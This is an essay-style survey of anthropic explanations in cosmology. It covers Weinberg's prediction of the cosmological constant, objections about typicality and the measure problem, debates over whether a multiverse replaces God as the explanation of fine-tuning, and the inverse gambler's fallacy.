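In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg used the formation of galaxies to set an upper limit on the cosmological constant, Λ. Matter thins out as the universe expands, but Λ stays the same. Once Λ dominates, the expansion accelerates and gravity can no longer gather matter into new galaxies. If this happens too early, no galaxies ever form. By Smolin's figures, the limit is about 200 times the present density of matter, or roughly a hundred times the value of Λ that astronomers have since measured. But theorists naturally expected Λ to be about 10¹²⁰ times the measured value.

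To get from a limit on Λ to a prediction, Weinberg and his collaborators assumed that only Λ varies and that the number of observers is proportional to the amount of matter in galaxies. They also assumed that P_M(Λ), the probability of each value before considering observers, is flat, so that equal ranges of Λ are equally common. Most smooth distributions would look flat across the range that permits galaxies, because that range is a minute part of the whole. Aguirre adds that a peak in that range would require a tiny energy scale in the underlying theory, which would itself explain Λ without reference to observers.

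*A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) compares Λ to a dart that landed 10⁻¹²⁰ cm from the bullseye. If darts land evenly over the board, a dart is 100 times less likely to land within a tenth of that distance. Λ is a single number, so for Λ the factor is only 10. We should therefore expect Λ to be small enough for galaxies to form, but not much smaller.

The measured Λ is about 0.7 of the critical density. Weinberg's group put the probability of a value that low or lower at 5% or 12%, depending on technical assumptions. Page's measure of typicality doubles that probability, giving 0.10 or 0.24. We also pass Vilenkin's test, which requires us to fall within the central 95% of the distribution. Vilenkin's chapter presents Λ as a successful anthropic prediction, and Weinberg had published his limit more than a decade before astronomers discovered the accelerating expansion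 in 1998. Butterfield distinguishes between explaining a value as typical of all universes and explaining it as likely to be observed, and the anthropic account of Λ does the latter.

The first of Smolin's two criticisms is that Weinberg's limit depends on the existence of galaxies, not of life. A robot or a "disembodied spirit" could derive it, and if Λ had turned out to be above the limit, astronomers would have had to explain how galaxies formed anyway. He is right about the limit. But the existence of galaxies only shows *that* Λ is small, and physicists wanted to know why. The multiverse is one possible answer, and the calculation that gives 5% or 12% does depend on counting observers.

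His other criticism is more damaging. Q is the strength of the density ripples that grow into galaxies. If Q is larger, galaxies form sooner, so a larger Λ interferes less with their formation. Smolin cites calculations by Michael Graesser and colleagues in which letting Q vary as well as Λ lowers the probability of a Λ as small as ours from around 10% to about 10⁻⁴. Aguirre reports that if the ratio of photons to baryons varies too, observers might exist with a Λ 10¹⁷ times ours. The prediction survives some variations, such as in neutrino masses. It also survives variation in Q if small values are much more common than large ones, but nobody has derived that distribution.

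Even with only Λ varying, the prediction now looks weaker. In 2018 a team that included Luke Barnes simulated galaxy formation with Λ up to 300 times its actual value. They found that a tenfold increase barely changed how many stars formed, because star formation in our universe peaked before the expansion began to accelerate. They concluded that the effect of Λ on galaxies was not sharp enough on its own to explain Λ's value, and that the prediction's success depended crucially on the measure.

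Ellis objected in 2008 that the calculation assumes what it is meant to support. If there is only one universe, a probability distribution over universes has no meaning, so the argument can show at most that a multiverse is consistent with Λ. Carr accepted that we can't know the true distribution and that a flat one may be too simple. But he argued that a spike at exactly the observed value would be as improbable as what it was supposed to explain.

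I think Ellis is right that the calculation can't prove a multiverse exists. But it is normal to test a hypothesis by assuming it and seeing what follows, and a hypothesis gains support if it makes the evidence less surprising than its rivals do. Smolin points out that Rafael Sorkin also predicted the right order of magnitude for Λ, from a rival theory in which spacetime consists of discrete points.

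All of this assumes that Λ is constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, has cast some doubt on that. In March 2025, its team combined its data with measurements of supernovae and the microwave background, and found that they favored changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova sample. Physicists disagree about how to interpret this result. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025), a critical review, cites work that blames an inconsistency between the galaxy and supernova data. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) cites a paper on whether excess smoothing in the Planck satellite's microwave data produces part of the signal.

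If dark energy does change, something like Weinberg's limit should survive, because it concerns how much dark energy there was while galaxies were forming. But physicists would have to redo the prediction with at least one more parameter, for the rate of change, and the results for Q show how much an extra parameter can matter. Physicists might also find a reason for Λ to be exactly zero, in which case some slowly changing field would be causing the acceleration. They would then no longer need to appeal to observers to explain why Λ is small, but they would have to explain why the field has so little energy.

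### May we assume that we are typical?

Smolin rejects the principle of mediocrity itself. He argues that everyone is typical of some groups and not of others, and notes that he doesn't live in the most populous city or country on Earth. His other example is the doomsday argument, in which someone assumes they are a typical human and concludes that about as many people will live after them as before. Anyone who reasoned this way a thousand years ago was wrong, and Smolin says the argument has failed in every case we can check.

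That test is unfair because we can only check people who lived early enough for their mistake to show. If humanity died out tomorrow, many people alive today would have been right to expect few successors. Smolin has a better and more general complaint, which is that the principle has no content until someone specifies which group of observers to count.

Hartle and Mark Srednicki raised a related objection in 2007. Suppose a theory implies that Jupiter has far more intelligent inhabitants than Earth. We would be atypical if the theory were true, so anyone who assumes we are typical has a reason to reject it without looking at Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki thought this absurd. They argued that no physical process picked us at random from all observers, so typicality is an assumption that people should state openly and test along with the theory.

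Jaume Garriga and Vilenkin replied that the reference class should contain only observers with exactly the same information as us. We know that we don't live on Jupiter, so its inhabitants don't count, however many there are. When observers in the class do an experiment, they split into groups that see different results, and the relative sizes of the groups give the probabilities. In practice, though, nobody can count observers with exactly our information, so Garriga and Vilenkin allow wider classes when the extra differences have no known bearing on the result. Galaxies then still serve as a proxy for observers, and someone has to judge which differences matter.

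Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, argues that typicality is not an assumption we can test in the way Hartle and Srednicki suggest. He would count exactly those observers we could be, given our background information. This seems a good rule, but the answer depends on what we treat as background. If we include the measured value of Λ, we can no longer explain it.

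In *Spectra of conditionalization and typicality in the multiverse*, Azhar (2016) calculated how much the assumption matters, using dark matter as his example. Dark matter might consist of several kinds of particle, with densities that vary among universes. Suppose there are three kinds, each equally likely to fall into any of ten density bands. By Azhar's formula, the average number of kinds in the highest occupied band is (3/10³) × (1² + 2² + … + 10²), or about 1.16, so we should expect one kind to dominate.

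Azhar then considers only universes with the total amount of dark matter we observe, about five times that of ordinary matter. If the theory treats all kinds of dark matter alike, the most probable result is that they contribute equally. But if we allow that we may be atypical, one kind can dominate again. If we found a single dominant kind, we therefore could not tell whether we had chosen the right condition, because a different condition with a different assumption about typicality predicts the same result.

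### Counting in an infinite multiverse

All of these methods need a finite number of observers, but eternal inflation produces infinitely many. Page wrote that no solution had won universal acceptance, and that a multiverse based on inflation could make no rigorous predictions without one. Bostrom avoided the difficulty by assuming a finite number of observers, of whom only a tiny minority were brains formed by chance. In a universe that expands forever, the stars eventually burn out while random fluctuations continue, so these "Boltzmann brains" could outnumber all other observers. Whether they do depends on the measure, and many physicists reject any measure that implies we are probably Boltzmann brains.

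The problem was still open in 2026. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* describes it as a new difficulty that comes with the multiverse's solution to the problem of Λ. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment, reporting that most approaches lead to similar conclusions, although none fully solves the problem. But its model is an easier case, in which every region ends up in the same vacuum. The choice of measure matters more for the anthropic explanation of Λ, which needs a great many different vacua.

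## Does a multiverse replace God as the explanation of fine-tuning?

A multiverse is only one possible reason why the constants permit life. Aguirre opens his chapter with four answers, which he calls an "essentially exhaustive list":

- We were lucky. The constants could easily have ruled out life, and by chance they didn't.
- Life arises under almost any constants, perhaps in forms that need no atoms.
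- Something set the constants so that life would appear. Aguirre has God in mind here, but also a universe that somehow creates itself, or advanced beings who travel back in time to adjust the Big Bang.
- Many universes exist, with different constants.

He adds that even if a deeper theory fixed every constant, it would still be luck that those values suited life.

In his second chapter, Carr gives three interpretations of the coincidences: a beneficent being arranged them, the universe cannot exist without consciousness, or there is a multiverse. The second comes from the physicist John Wheeler, who suggested that observers help make the universe real by observing it. Aguirre counts this idea as a kind of design. Carr leaves out luck and the possibility that many kinds of universe could support life. The latter omission is unfortunate, because work on stars with bound diprotons suggests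 that habitable universes may be less rare than physicists once assumed.

Aguirre thinks the multiverse has an advantage because inflation and string theory give physicists independent reasons to expect one. He knows of no such scientific argument for the other answers. But luck hardly needs one, since it doesn't require anything extra to exist, and people who believe in God usually have reasons that aren't meant to be scientific.

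### God or the multiverse?

Physicists often reduce the four answers to two. According to *Why it's not as simple as God vs the multiverse* (2008), Weinberg told the biologist Richard Dawkins that really impressive fine-tuning would leave only "a benevolent designer or a multiverse", though he didn't think a designer would be a genuine explanation. Carr writes in his introduction that Weinberg and the string theorist Leonard Susskind like the multiverse partly because it seems to dispense with a designer. He also cites the philosopher Neil Manson, who called the multiverse the last resort of the desperate atheist.

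Carr finds the choice between God and a multiverse "too simplistic", because a Creator could act through a multiverse. He doubts that science will ever settle whether God exists. He also says in a Buddha at the Gas Pump interview, *Physics, Psychic Phenomena & Beyond*, that a greater intelligence could create many universes as easily as one.

His best-known remark on the subject seems to contradict this. "If you don't want God, you'd better have a multiverse," he told Folger (2008), in *Science's Alternative to an Intelligent Creator*. But this is strictly advice to atheists, and a believer can accept it and still believe in either one universe or many. ASA's *Why is an explanation needed?*, a page from an American association of Christians in science, lists the four combinations of one or many universes, designed or undesigned. It rejects only the single undesigned universe, as "extremely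 improbable". An atheist could still choose that option and attribute fine-tuning to luck, though nobody can say how improbable that luck would be.

Some religious critics go further and say that physicists invented the multiverse to avoid God. Cardinal Christoph Schönborn, the Archbishop of Vienna, said so in the New York Times in 2005. This is partly true. In *Living in a Simulated Universe*, his chapter of Carr's book, Barrow writes that some cosmologists did suggest the multiverse to avoid concluding that a Grand Designer had made the universe for life. But physicists developed inflation and string theory to solve other problems, and Weinberg doesn't seem to have been looking for a multiverse. When Don Page asked him in about 1983 whether the constants might vary, he answered, "I would find that very depressing." In any case, people's motives for proposing a theory don't tell us whether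 it is true.

Page, an evangelical Christian and cosmologist, wrote *Does God So Love the Multiverse?* (2008) mainly to persuade other Christians that they need not oppose the multiverse. He compares it to Darwin's theory of evolution, which removed one argument for God, that each species was separately designed, but did not show that God doesn't exist. Some conservative theologians accepted evolution, among them Benjamin Warfield, who contributed to *The Fundamentals*, the essays that gave fundamentalism its name. Page thinks Christians who rely on separately designed constants could be making the same mistake as those who relied on separately designed species. He adds that God, being infinitely creative, might well have made far more than we can see.

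Weinberg uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose, but he and Page disagree less than one might expect. Weinberg told Folger that the multiverse removes one argument for a benevolent creator without ruling one out, and Page accepts that. Page's argument removes a conflict between Christianity and the multiverse, but it gives someone who doesn't already believe in God very little reason to start.

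### Does the multiverse itself need a designer?

The philosopher Robin Collins tries to supply such a reason. In *The multiverse hypothesis* (2007), his chapter of Carr's book, he argues that modern cosmology is compatible with theism and arguably suggests it. A process that generates universes has to be well structured to produce even one with life. Collins has compared it to his bread machine, which must be built correctly to make loaves. He thinks the process that varies the constants may need a designer even if the constants themselves no longer do.

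In *The problem of what exists*, the physicist Paul Davies, who is not arguing for God, lists eleven things that the string theory multiverse takes for granted, including quantum mechanics, a whole number of space dimensions, and a law-governed mechanism for making universes. In *Multiverse Cosmological Models*, he also argues that most possible multiverses would contain no life. Suppose an underlying theory links two constants, so that as they vary from universe to universe they trace a curve on a graph. Life needs both constants to fall within one small patch of the graph, and most curves would miss it. We would then have to explain why the real multiverse follows one of the few curves that pass through the patch.

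This shows that a multiverse leaves something unexplained, but not that the unexplained part is fine-tuned. Needing quantum mechanics differs from needing a number to fall within a narrow range, and nobody knows how to assign a probability to quantum mechanics. The curve example has the same weakness, because "most curves" means nothing until someone specifies how to count them. If string theory has no adjustable constants and includes universes like ours, the design argument loses its most impressive part, the narrow numerical ranges. Collins is left with the older question of why the laws permit life anywhere.

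Tegmark could avoid even that question, because in his Level IV multiverse every mathematical structure exists, so nothing has to be selected. He argues that the whole set can be simpler than its members. Davies illustrates this with an endless row of evenly spaced points. The spacing alone describes the whole row, but a random selection of the points needs a very long description, and so do the points left over.

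Collins replies that Tegmark's claim does not explain why the laws of physics are beautiful. Observers need laws that permit life, but it is hard to see why they need elegant ones, so the selection effect does not explain the elegance. Page similarly worries that a structure chosen at random from all mathematical structures would be far more chaotic than what we see. He finds Tegmark's later proposal, which keeps only computable structures, more hopeful. Like the curve argument, both objections need a way to count structures. They also need a standard of beauty, and physicists may have formed theirs by studying the laws we happen to have.

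Collins must also explain why a designer would want life or beauty. In *Clarifying the Case for Cosmic Design* (2008), he concedes that fine-tuning "gives us no reason to believe in a generic design hypothesis". A designer with unknown aims might have preferred an empty universe. To predict life, Collins needs a designer who values it, and a critic can say that he has chosen the designer to fit the evidence. His best answer is that people believed in a good God long before anyone measured the constants. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how plausible such a God was before considering fine-tuning.

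The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues in *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse* (2012) that a limited multiverse would make little difference to the fine-tuning argument for God. He judges an explanation partly by its simplicity and partly by whether the evidence would be unlikely if the explanation were false. A multiverse should matter most to the second test, because if some godless process would probably produce life somewhere, life is no longer unlikely without God. Swinburne therefore has to maintain that such a process would itself be unlikely, and he faces the same difficulty as Collins in saying how unlikely.

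Stoeger makes the more modest claim that even a proven multiverse would not be an *ultimate* explanation of fine-tuning. He writes that it could be a good scientific explanation, much as the huge number of stars helps to explain why one of them has a planet like Earth. But we could still ask where the physics that generates the universes came from and whether it needs fine-tuning too, and he thinks these questions lead to an infinite regress.

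A naturalist can agree with Stoeger about this and decline to look for an ultimate explanation. The physicist Sean Carroll does so in *Turtles Much of the Way Down* (Preposterous Universe, 2007). "At the end of the day the laws are what they are," he writes, and people create meaning and purpose for themselves. Theists end their explanation with God rather than the laws, usually arguing that God exists necessarily or is simpler than any set of laws, but naturalists accept neither claim. No astronomical observation seems likely to decide between the two positions, which supports Carr's doubt that science can settle the matter.

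### Davies's slippery slope and his "third way"

Davies objects to both explanations. He called an infinity of unseen universes "just as ad hoc as invoking an unseen Creator" and thought it required "the same leap of faith" (New York Times, quoted in Philocrites' *cosmology op ed*, 2003).

He also argued that multiverse explanations, used without limit, lead to an absurd conclusion. A large enough multiverse contains a vast number of civilisations. Some of them will learn to simulate worlds with conscious inhabitants, and each could run a great many simulations, whose inhabitants might run more. Simulated universes would then outnumber real ones, so a randomly chosen observer would probably live in a simulation. But if our world is a simulation, we have no reason to think that the physics we observe applies anywhere else, and we lose the reason that physics gave us for believing in other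 universes.

The argument assumes that a computer can be conscious, and it relies on the same disputed assumption that we are typical observers. It also doesn't depend on a multiverse, since Bostrom's version needs only civilisations with enough computing power, which one large universe could supply. If every step is right, Davies has shown only that we couldn't trust our evidence for a multiverse, which might still exist. He was less severe in *Multiverse Cosmological Models*, where he wrote that the theory makes some observable predictions and that some version of it is reasonable.

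Barrow finds it ironic that the multiverse, which some cosmologists may have hoped would get rid of a designer, brings the gods back "in unlimited numbers" through simulation, as programmers who can set the constants, work miracles or switch the simulation off. He suggests that these programmers would probably take short cuts, as film animators do when they imitate light on a lake without calculating it from the laws of optics. Their knowledge of physics might also be incomplete, so that small errors built up and they had to install updates. The inhabitants could see this as a slow drift in the constants. Error-correcting codes might also cause sudden glitches, in which the laws seemed to fail for a moment.

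Barrow was among the astronomers who reported in 2001 that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, might have been slightly different in the distant past. More precise measurements have not confirmed the change. A real drift would be poor evidence of programmers, since physicists could explain it by a slowly changing field. The absence of drift wouldn't count against programmers either, because they might be careful enough to prevent it. Barrow's suggestion is entertaining, but it is another of the one-way predictions that Smolin complained about.

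Davies (2002), in *Universe or multiverse, that is the question?*, asked whether a "Third Way" could explain the universe without a designer or a multiverse. He has since looked for it in the nature of physical law. Physicists usually treat the laws as perfect, eternal mathematics that affects the universe without being affected by it. Wheeler doubted this, and so did Rolf Landauer, a physicist who studied the limits of computation. Landauer thought a law should require only calculations that the real universe could carry out.

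In *The problem of what exists*, Davies cites an estimate that the observable universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, which would limit how exact the laws of physics can be. The universe could hold less when it was younger, so the laws would have been vaguer then and would have "congealed" as it aged. In *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound for Complexity, Quantum Information*, he compares the laws to software and the universe to the hardware that runs it.

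One consequence might be testable. Fully describing 400 entangled particles, each with two possible states, can require 2⁴⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10¹²⁰. Davies therefore predicted that a quantum computer with more than about 400 entangled components would not work as expected. Engineers have built processors with more components than that, but this alone doesn't test the prediction, because it applies only to states so thoroughly entangled that they have no shorter description.

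Even if Davies is right, he has not yet explained fine-tuning. The laws might have congealed into a form that permits no life, and he would still have to say why they didn't. He admits that why some laws exist and others don't "remains an unsolved problem".

### The lottery winner and the dice

In 2008 Carr and Ellis compared the inference from fine-tuning to many universes with the reasoning of a lottery winner, who naturally supposes that other people bought tickets too. The philosopher Ian Hacking had attacked this kind of reasoning in 1987 as the "inverse gambler's fallacy", and Roger White developed the objection in 2000. Carr does not discuss this objection in his introduction, although it threatens the most popular argument for a multiverse.

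The gambler's fallacy is to think that a double six is due after many failures. The inverse gambler's fallacy is to see a double six and conclude that there have been many earlier rolls. Suppose you walk into a room just as someone rolls a double six. The chance was 1 in 36 whether it was the first roll of the night or the hundredth, so you have learned nothing about earlier rolls.

If you had instead heard only that *somebody* rolled a double six that night, the news would favour a hundred rolls over one by about 34 to 1. The chance of at least one double six is 1/36, or about 3%, with one roll, and 1 − (35/36)¹⁰⁰, or about 94%, with a hundred.

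Page reasons in this second way. He writes that if one universe in 10ᴹ could fit our observations, 10ᴺ different universes exist, and N is larger than M, it might not be surprising that a universe like ours exists. For string theory he suggests, very roughly, that N is 500 and M is 200. White would answer that this makes it likely that *some* universe permits life, but our evidence is that *this* one does. The other universes had no effect on our constants, just as the other rolls had no effect on the dice you saw. Carr and Ellis's lottery has the same flaw. A ticket's chance of matching the winning numbers doesn't depend on how many others were sold, and the winner's conclusion seems natural mainly because we already know that lotteries sell a lot of tickets.

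Supporters of the multiverse reply that the dice example leaves out the selection effect, which Friederich includes when he states the standard argument in the *Introduction* to *Multiverse Theories* (2021). In a better comparison, someone is asleep in the room, and the players wake her only when they roll a double six. If she wakes, she has good reason to think there were many rolls, because after a single roll she would probably still be asleep.

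White changes the example so that each of many sleepers has a separate pair of dice and is woken only if that pair lands on a double six. Each sleeper has a 1 in 36 chance of waking, however many others there are. There is still a selection effect, since no one wakes to see a failed roll, but a sleeper who wakes can no longer infer anything about the others. The reply therefore works only if extra universes give *us* extra chances to exist.

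White thinks we would not have had another chance, because a different universe with the right constants would have contained different observers. His critics doubt that we can single out our universe in this way before asking how probable its constants were. Manson and Michael Thrush pointed out in 2003 that if we insist on explaining why *this* universe permits life, we weaken the design argument too, because a designer who wanted life had no obvious reason to put it here rather than in some other possible universe. White's objection also matters much less to physicists who believe in a multiverse because of inflation or string theory, since they don't infer it from fine-tuning.

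Philosophers had still not settled the question in 2025 and 2026. Philip Goff accepts the objection and rejects the multiverse explanation, but he argues for some kind of purpose in the universe itself rather than an all-powerful God. Kenneth Boyce and Philip Swenson go further in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse*. Judging by its title and its abstract on PhilArchive, the paper argues that if Hacking and White are right, fine-tuning is evidence against a multiverse. One possible reason is that a designer who wanted life and made only one universe would have to tune that one, while a designer who made many could tune some of the others and leave ours barren.
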